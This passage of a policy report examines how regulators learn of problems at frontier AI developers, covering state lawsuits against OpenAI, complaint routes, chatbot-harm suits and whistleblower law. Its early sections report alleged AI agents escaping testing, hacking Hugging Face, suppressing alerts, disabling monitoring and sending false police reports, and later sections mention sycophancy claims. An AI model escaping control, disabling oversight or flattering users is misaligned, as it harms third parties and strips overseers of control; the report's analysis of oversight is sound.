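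California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served his own subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into security incidents at OpenAI and invites anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward. The week before, OpenAI had itself disclosed more cases, in which its agents interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI looked forward to giving Bonta's office information.

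Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports an allegation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

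In its complaint, California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the suit began, at most about a third of the total. NPR notes that outside researchers had also independently found fewer incidents than OpenAI admitted to.

As IBTimes UK points out, eighty losses of control are not eighty attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Some may have been trivial. The state may not know which ones were, since it accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knows about. It is also unclear how much the subpoena contributed to the admission, because OpenAI was already publishing cases and might have reached a similar total later without it. Still, this is the only time in the episode that a government learned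 something important about OpenAI's testing that the public did not already know.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". In a statement to the Associated Press, published in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to OpenAI's work since July, including detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. None of the passages quoted by NPR, the Associated Press or CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) addresses the figure of 80.

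Pusateri has a point about the other companies. Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. The timing suggests that the news from OpenAI prompted them to check their own records, or at least made them more willing to talk about such incidents. Outsiders learned of these cases only when the companies chose to disclose them.

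Two later episodes in the complaint show how OpenAI's monitoring has changed since July. On September 20, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, whereas the July attack took a week to come to light, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The second episode resembles the earlier example of an agent that switches off the logs. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

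California sued under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up profits from the practices at issue, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for every violation the state proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count violations quite differently, but at that rate the order to change practices would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

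Covino and colleagues had warned, before any of the August reports, that state AI laws were unlikely to compel answers about the incident and that the public would depend on voluntary disclosure. They were right about the AI laws, but attorneys general used ordinary consumer protection powers to demand answers. Those powers depended on a known incident, so if Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in, or OpenAI had not admitted its role, the attorneys general would have had no reason to send a letter, let alone a subpoena.

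### What each channel contributed

Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have heard from an insider before the attack. Covino and colleagues mention media reports that OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to something like it, but a regulator would not have learned about the events of May 26 or June 27 from a general warning.

No regulator could check for itself either, because SB 53 lacks a verification mechanism and the other three laws were not yet enforceable. An inspector visiting OpenAI once a month would have made at least one visit between May 26, when agents first reached the internet, and July 8, when they did so again after the rebuild. But if the June 27 alert was the only record she was likely to notice, her visit would have had to fall in the 11 days between the alert and July 8, and a monthly visit had about a 37% chance of doing so. She would then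 have had to disagree with the on-call staff about stopping the test.

Delays in the table run from July 11, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. The last row shows what investigation added once the attack was public, rather than a separate channel.

| Channel | What it could have revealed | What it did reveal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint by the victim | The break-in, but not its source | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public about the break-in, with no culprit | About 2 days to notice, 5 to go public, 9 to learn the source |
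| Whistleblower | The signs of late May, and the decision on June 27 to let the test continue | Nothing that is publicly known | None came forward publicly; OpenAI itself disclosed the signs after 46 days |
| Incident report by OpenAI | The July 5 compromise of its internal service, then the attack | No legally required report; OpenAI announced its role voluntarily | 10 days |
| Routine inspection | Any of the signs from May 26 onwards, if inspectors read the right records | Nothing, because no regulator was inspecting | Not applicable |
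| *Investigation by the states* | Other incidents, and who inside OpenAI knew of them | More than 80 losses of control, according to California | About 4 months |

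## What can complaints reveal about a frontier developer?

Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems but could not name the attacker. People hurt through a chatbot are usually better placed to complain, because they or their families know which product was involved and may still have the conversation. Complaints should therefore work at least as well for chatbot harms as for any other harm from AI.

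Most of these people have gone to court before going to any regulator. Officials can still read their lawsuits, and a state attorney general who finds one convincing can open an inquiry.

### From families to attorneys general

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI in August 2025. That November, two advocacy groups filed seven more suits in California for teenagers and adults, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The groups allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear.

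In December, a coalition of 42 states sent OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI a warning letter urging them to protect vulnerable chatbot users. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, then subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026 (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The coalition wants records on advertising, health data, sycophancy, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and how ChatGPT treats minors and elderly people. It also wants internal company policies (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*). OpenAI says it is cooperating. Neither article identifies a complaint that prompted the inquiry, but its subjects overlap so much with those of the family suits that the suits seem likely to have had some influence.

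Florida drew on private lawsuits when, on June 1, it became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Raine's conversations from his family's suit, and it also quotes from the suit of a woman whose husband died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to the state's lawyers, the gunman had asked ChatGPT how many people he would have to kill to become notorious. The widow had sued only three weeks before the state did, though Florida had already opened a criminal investigation in April.

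Eight more states sued on October 14, each in its own courts. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that these lawsuits also refer to the families' wrongful-death cases. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's protections for younger users and said it would keep improving its safeguards.

The states want civil penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. No family complained about self-improving models, but after a visible harm drew their attention to OpenAI, the officials also addressed a danger that has no victims yet.

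### What the complainants held

The Raine family had their son's messages with ChatGPT, so they could quote replies that, by their account, encouraged him and discouraged him from leaving a sign that someone might have found. Few people harmed by a product have such a complete record of what it did.

Florida's lawyers had less evidence of their own. They claim personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and allege everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but did not witness it. Much of their material comes from press reports and published studies. In one study, a psychiatrist presented difficult situations to several chatbots, including ChatGPT. In 90% of cases, the chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. Outsiders can run a test like this only on a model that the company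 has released.

The complainants in British Columbia knew even less. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school, and 27 others were wounded. OpenAI had closed the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had considered alerting the police but decided against it, and that the killer evaded the ban with a second account. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

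The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March. People who had been at the shooting, including students, filed thirty more complaints in a San Francisco federal court on September 2 (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province sued there on September 21, partly to recover the cost of a new school.

The plaintiffs could do all of this without seeing what the killer had written. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused provincial officials' request for the chats. In July the Government of British Columbia (2026) had cited internal OpenAI reports that safety staff flagged the violent prompts months before the attack. A court could order OpenAI to produce the chats, but the company has asked to have the families' suits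 dismissed, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

So the further people are from the conversation, the less evidence they have. A user's family may have all of it, while a user's victims have only what the police find and the company admits. If OpenAI had said nothing, the Tumbler Ridge families might still have learned about ChatGPT from the killer's devices, but they would have had little reason to suspect that the company's staff had noticed anything.

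### Harms without a complainant

Nobody outside OpenAI could have complained about the danger during the eight months between the ban and the shooting. According to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*, the families' lawyers allege that the company stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". OpenAI says it did not report the case because it saw no evidence of an imminent attack. If the lawyers are right about the number, OpenAI has thousands of similar cases on file. Most of those users will presumably never hurt anyone, and a regulator who wanted to know how well the company judges them would have to ask for the files.

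Other victims don't know whom to name in a complaint. A police department, for example, would have trouble telling a false tip sent by an AI agent from any other false tip. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (November 2026), a suit joined by the consumer group Public Citizen and two others, collected press reports of AI agents acting without human control. One agent had sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another had got into an Australian government healthcare database. The press reports that the groups cite appeared in late September, but California's lawyers date OpenAI's access to non-public Australian government data to June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

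When harm is spread thinly across many people, officials learn about it through research, if at all. Florida's lawyers cite an international study in which about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events contained errors. People usually ask a chatbot about the news because they don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to spot a wrong one. The lawyers also cite a four-week study in which participants who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less with other people. That comparison can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more, and no participant could have worked that out from their own case.

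### Where a complaint goes

In California, anyone can report a "critical safety incident" through a confidential online portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). SB 53 requires the report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

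The definition excludes most of what people would want to report. The Tumbler Ridge attack would probably not have qualified even if ChatGPT had helped plan it. The attack killed or wounded 35 people, but the law requires more than 50 for a catastrophic risk, and a user planning a shooting is not a model escaping control. Attorneys general instead used consumer protection and nuisance law, which have no minimum number of deaths.

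One of Europe's three complaint routes is Article 85 of the AI Act. It lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. The complainant need not have suffered harm. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act doesn't require it to give the complainant a decision.

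The Act currently gives people fewer grounds for complaint than its text suggests, because its high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Once they apply, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, organisations that use these systems will have to tell people about them and, where a decision significantly affects someone, explain the system's part in it. That would give the rejected job applicants described earlier the notice they lacked.

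Companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model have a second route, a direct complaint to the AI Office under Article 89. They must name a contact at the model's provider, set out the facts and the provisions at issue, and explain why they think the provider broke the Act. They can add their own evidence, which may be substantial, since a business that sends a model millions of requests has its own logs and tests. But the business also depends on the provider and may find it easier to switch models than to accuse the provider.

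The third is an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Commission appoints. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The AI Office may then demand documents or evaluate the model. An alert requires neither a victim nor a breach of the law, so this route suits risks that have not yet hurt anyone. The panel still needs a reason for suspicion, and it can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf.

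| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | What officials do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California portal | Anyone | A critical safety incident | May review the report |
| EU complaint to a national authority | Any person or organisation | Grounds to think someone broke the AI Act | Take it into account |
| EU complaint to the AI Office | Companies building on a general-purpose model | A reasoned case against the model's provider | May investigate |
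| EU qualified alert | The scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete EU-wide risk, or that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria | May demand information or evaluate the model |

None of the four obliges officials to open an investigation.

### Advocacy groups as stand-ins

Even when nobody has been harmed, a campaign group can compare what a developer promised with what it did. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, tried this in February 2026, days after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute.

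Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework requires safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before the release, and argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework.

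OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied instead on proxy tests, and said that these and its experts' judgement suggested that the model lacked such autonomy. The Midas Project objected that a previous, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

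A careful reader could find the mismatch between the two public documents, but settling the argument would require the test records and the experts' reasons, which only OpenAI has. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome has become public. California sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack and under other laws.

This sort of complaint also depends on how much a company publishes. The Midas Project had grounds for its complaint because OpenAI had written a fairly specific commitment and then announced that a model had triggered it. A developer with a vaguer framework would be harder to catch in a violation, which gives every developer a reason to keep its framework vague.

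The November suit by Public Citizen and the other groups is much broader. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law, seeking a court order to restrain the companies. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property through the practice they object to, so even a group acting for the public must show its own loss.

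The groups rely heavily on the companies' own statements. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. These statements are good evidence that executives take the danger seriously, but a regulator can't learn from them which company has skipped which precaution. The suit's list of incidents comes from newspapers that any official could read.

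### Who complains at work

The best evidence on whether complaints point regulators to the right places comes from American workplaces. In 2004, complaints from workers prompted 78% of inspections by the Wage and Hour Division, the federal agency that enforces minimum wage and overtime law. In *Why Complain?* (2005), David Weil and Amanda Pyles examined whether such complaints came from the places where violations occurred.

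Weil and Pyles compared how often workers in each industry complained under wage law and workplace safety law with how well employers in that industry complied. Complaints were a poor guide to where violations were most common. According to Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, Weil and Pyles found that violations of labour standards predicted very little of the variation in complaints per worker. For overtime, they later estimated about 130 violations for every complaint, a ratio that varied enormously between industries, as Weil (2010) reports in *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement*.

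Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer survey of retail and food service workers, *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*. Violations affected 38% of workers. Of those affected, just over a quarter complained, mostly to their managers, and 1.4% complained to a state or federal agency. At those rates, a workforce of 1,000 would have 380 affected workers and about five reports to the government. Workers held back from complaining because they feared retaliation, and union members were about eight times as likely to complain to the government.

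Grittner and Johnson's results are less discouraging on average. They studied complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, and used inspections that followed serious injuries to measure danger. Across counties and industries, complaints were more frequent where injuries had been more frequent the year before. But as the share of Hispanic workers increased, injuries rose and complaints fell.

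To test whether fear was the cause, Grittner and Johnson used Secure Communities, a programme that required local agencies to share arrested people's fingerprints with immigration officials. Counties joined it at different times between 2008 and 2013. They estimate that the programme cut complaints by at least 18% in an entirely Hispanic workforce relative to one with no Hispanic workers. The effect disappeared where a union represented the workers.

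Nobody has made the same comparison for AI users because there is no independent measure of how often chatbots harm them. But some harmed users may not complain. A teenager may be hiding the conversations from his parents, and someone whose delusions a chatbot has reinforced may not think anything is wrong. The cases that reach court probably over-represent deaths that left a transcript and a family able to sue, so the number of suits is a poor guide to how common the harm is.

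Weil suggests two ways to learn more from a biased sample of complaints. He sorts industries by their complaint and violation rates, and would have inspectors look hardest at complaints from industries where violations are common but complaints are rare. He would also pool complaints that involve the same company at the top of a chain, such as a hotel brand that may cover many separately owned properties. The AI equivalent would be to record which developer's model was behind each complaint, which might reveal that complaints about a tutoring app, a companion app and a customer service bot concern the same model.

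### What an inspector would not have asked

Complainants also know things that officials don't. Grittner and Johnson point out that workers are more likely than a central agency to know where the hazards are, and OSHA could inspect less than 1% of its eight million workplaces in 2016. An AI regulator could visit every frontier developer, but its inspectors might never think to look for some of the problems.

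An inspector who visited OpenAI in 2025 with a list of catastrophic risks would have asked about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but would have had little reason to ask when staff should report a user to the police or what the company tells users after a ban. The Tumbler Ridge families raised both questions in court. They allege that OpenAI advises suspended users on how to resume using the service, including how to get around the 30-day suspension. OpenAI has said that it would have reported the account at issue under guidelines it adopted after June 2025.

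Complaints can also change behaviour before officials act. When Secure Communities made Hispanic workers less willing to complain, injuries rose by at least 16% in an entirely Hispanic workforce relative to one with no Hispanic workers. Grittner and Johnson attribute the rise to employers spending less on safety because they expected fewer complaints. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, within weeks of the Raine family's suit. The timing doesn't prove that the suit prompted them, and Florida's lawyers object that the controls do little unless a parent's account is linked to the child's, which OpenAI does not require.

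## When do insiders speak up, and what protects them?

The families who sued OpenAI had chat transcripts as evidence. But when a problem stays inside a company, only its staff can report it, and most of them have good reasons not to.

### An employee's choice

Take a safety engineer who learns that her employer is still using an internal agent that failed a safety test. Her report will do some good only if officials believe her and then act. Call the chance of that p. V is the largest sum she would give up to see the problem fixed, which is a crude way of putting a price on conscience. Against this she must weigh q, the chance that the company works out who reported it, and L, what she would lose if it did. Leaving aside her time and worry, she will report if

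p × V > q × L

L includes her salary, her shares, any legal fees and her standing with the few other companies that might hire her. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

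Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million (L) if exposed, and the chance of exposure (q) is one half, so her expected loss is $1 million. If she thinks officials have a 10% chance of acting, she will report only if a fix is worth more than $10 million to her. If she thinks the chance is 50%, the threshold falls to $2 million, and if the chance of exposure also drops to 10%, it falls to $400,000. These figures are illustrative, but under the formula, making action five times as likely lowers the threshold as much as making exposure five times less likely. A regulator with a reputation for ignoring tips would have to offer a great deal of protection to make up for it.

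A bookkeeper who finds a forged invoice knows that forgery is a crime, but an AI engineer may be right that a model is too dangerous to run even though nobody has broken a law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations. In a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that these laws were inadequate because the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

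Such risks are also harder to prove. An official can check an invoice, but the danger of a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone is a matter of judgement, and the company will have experts who judge it differently. So p tends to be low in the cases where the law protects her least.

### When only five people know

A promise of anonymity gives an insider little protection when few other people knew the secret. Suppose five people at a developer know that an agent failed its test, and one of them tells a regulator. If the regulator starts asking about it, the company would have a one in five chance of naming the source by guessing at random. If access records show that only two of the five opened the results, the chance rises to one in two. If one of them objected in a meeting the week before, the company would have an obvious suspect.

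The most useful tips are the most dangerous to give because so few people could have given them. Thousands of people could have told an official that OpenAI staff were worried about containment, but very few could have said that on June 27 the on-call staff had advised against stopping a hacking test that had set off a security alert.

California requires large developers to have anonymous internal reporting channels, but *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, warns that companies can probably work out who filed a report, particularly if they let only a limited group of staff use the channel. The law does not explicitly bar them from trying.

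Officials can give a source away. If an inspector asks for one particular log on the first morning of her first visit, the company will conclude that somebody talked. She can disguise the tip by asking for a month of logs from several teams, though she will then have more to read. This is easier for an agency that visits on a schedule, because the company is used to its requests for records. If an agency acts only on tips, the company can infer from any inspection that it received one.

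### Evidence from other industries

Almost everything researchers know about whistleblowers comes from outside AI. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) studies 30 people picked at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours per case reading interviews, news reports and academic work. They then filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer and the motive, giving a range where the record was unclear.

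At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to act at least partly for moral reasons. At least a third also bore a grudge. Employers retaliated against 57% to 67% of them and unjustly dismissed 20% to 30%. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43% to 57% and helped the careers of a few.

Fear of retaliation (q × L in the formula) weighed on at least 43% of them, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said (p). Social pressure weighed on at least 47%.

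Half of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Many had therefore already complained to the people they would later expose. That may help explain why only four sought anonymity, since an employee who has argued with her manager is the obvious suspect when a regulator calls. Beri and Baker attribute the low number to psychological stress and to their sample, because cases with a named whistleblower are more likely to become famous.

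The sample has larger problems, which the paper acknowledges. It contains only people who spoke up and succeeded, so it cannot show what separated them from colleagues who stayed silent. Retaliation attracts news coverage, so famous cases may overstate how common it is. The sample is also so small that, even if it were representative, 17 cases of retaliation in 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

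*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The study could not count frauds that never came to light, so it doesn't show how many employees knew about a fraud and stayed silent.

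Much of this probably carries over to AI, because insiders see what others can't and employers everywhere can punish them. But the median organisation in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 employees, among whom a source could sometimes hide. Beri and Baker also describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, which makes speaking up socially harder, and its high pay gives insiders more money to lose. An AI regulator may also have to decide whether a test was good enough, which is harder to check than whether a company's accounts match its bank statements.

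An AI regulator has the advantage that few companies employ frontier researchers, so officials could brief nearly all of the relevant staff in person and explain what counts as a violation. Similarly, Beri and Baker recommend a body to advise potential whistleblowers on whether they have reasonable cause to think a violation has occurred.

### Warnings and disclosures

Some AI employees have spoken up publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a public statement in early September 2026. He later told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, according to the Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*. *The Law of Stop* recounts that in July, 1,293 employees of frontier companies had called for an international capacity to "deliberately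 pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Insiders' public warnings about the AI industry as a whole give lawmakers a reason to act, because they show that the people closest to the technology are alarmed by where it is heading. An inspector can't do much with them, though, since they don't point to any particular act, date or record. But if an employee says that a named model failed a named test in March and that staff went on using it, an official can check the claim with a single request for documents.

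The two also differ in how much the speaker risks. Dario Amodei signed the July statement, so an Anthropic employee who signed it took little risk at work. Coxon gave up a job, which is better evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. Someone who discloses a specific fact may break a confidentiality agreement, and the fact will often reveal who she is. Public warnings are therefore a poor guide to how much insiders would disclose if it were safe. Some may have told officials in confidence, without the public knowing.

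OpenAI's treatment of three safety researchers shows how blurred the line between normal work and disclosure can be. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, recounts the dispute. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

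All three reject this and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people. He says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

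OpenAI repeated its accusation on social media but, according to Koch, gave no further evidence. A company must be able to dismiss staff who mishandle secrets, and these three may have done so, but neither their former colleagues nor outsiders can tell. Anyone whose job involves talking to outside evaluators now has a reason to tell them less.

An earlier dismissal was just as hard to judge from outside. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who also campaign for whistleblower protection, say that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. Whistleblower laws try to make retaliation easier to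 prove.

### What California protects

SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code. They are strongest for "covered employees", defined in FindLaw's copy of the code as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against covered employees for reporting a violation of SB 53, or use a contract to stop them from reporting one.

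She can also report a danger that breaks no law, if it is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but she doesn't have to be right. She may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate the problem.

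An insider who sues has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. The code's section on these lawsuits, as printed by FindLaw, lets a court intervene while the case continues and requires it to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. These rules would help someone whose employer gives an unrelated reason for firing her.

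Other employees have narrower rights. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the government. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so the general law now covers reports of those violations too. The Institute for Law & AI considers this expansion SB 53's major success.

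The catastrophic-risk protection is much narrower than it seems. A risk of 49 deaths would fall short of the law's threshold, and hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents would not count, so a chatbot that endangers users one at a time would not qualify. A risk that a model will carry out a cyberattack on its own can qualify, but generally not if a person directs the attack. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and harms from information that is publicly available elsewhere.

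Suppose an engineer on call at OpenAI on June 27 had thought the hacking test should stop and had called the attorney general. Agents were probing the company's own network, and few people would have had reasonable cause to foresee a catastrophe on the scale the law requires. The engineer's best hope of protection would have been to show that OpenAI had broken its published framework. Sayidali and colleagues consider a similar case and think it unclear whether existing law would protect the employee. A vague framework is hard to break, so a developer that writes one also narrows what its staff can safely report.

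The law also leaves unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI points out that theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, so the term might include everyone who works on information security. A court might instead limit it to a few members of the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible. The law does not protect contractors, though frontier companies often use them to run safety evaluations and to attack models in search of weaknesses, or the outside organisations that evaluate models.

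Outside evaluators and journalists are not permitted recipients, even when the danger is imminent, so a covered employee who discloses information to them isn't protected. An employee who thinks an evaluator should know about a failed test depends on her employer to agree.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a warning. But although an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, she needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim. If the company identifies and fires a sincere employee with weak evidence, she may have no claim under SB 53.

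The Institute for Law & AI sees three further weaknesses in the government's role. The law doesn't require officials to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. And California's labour commissioner can fine a company only up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, about 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". A successful lawsuit could cost the company more, but the employee would have to bring it.

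### New York, Europe and Congress

New York has no whistleblower rule written specifically for AI. An early version of the RAISE Act included protections for employees, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in two ways. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors, and it protects reports of significant danger to even one person, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

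On September 17, 2026, New York's attorney general asked AI workers to tell her office about "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can report confidentially through a secure portal. The legal website Mondaq lists laws she could use to act on their reports, including the state's data security statute, the federal law against computer hacking and, once it takes effect, the RAISE Act. In November she announced a new unit to enforce the state's AI laws, but she was still hiring lawyers for it (The Legal 500, 2026, *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*). Until she has staff who can judge technical tips, p may stay low however safe the portal is.

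Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. Unlike SB 53, it also covers relatives who might face retaliation at work because of a whistleblower's report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this gap in SB 53 matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for instance when authorities have failed to act on their report or the public is in imminent danger.

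The directive covers breaches of law, but this limits it less than it would in the United States. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who reports that her company has neglected such a risk is also reporting a possible breach. A larger drawback is that the directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, and it is doubtful how much these could help a researcher whose employer fires her in San Francisco.

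The United States has no federal equivalent. In May 2025, Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Sponsors said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were deterring staff from talking to the government, according to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

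That wording sets no minimum number of deaths, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the labour secretary, then go to federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer couldn't use a contract to force the dispute into private arbitration. Like SB 53, the bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press or outside evaluators. Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to fast-track the original bill, but it was still pending when The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) appeared in November.

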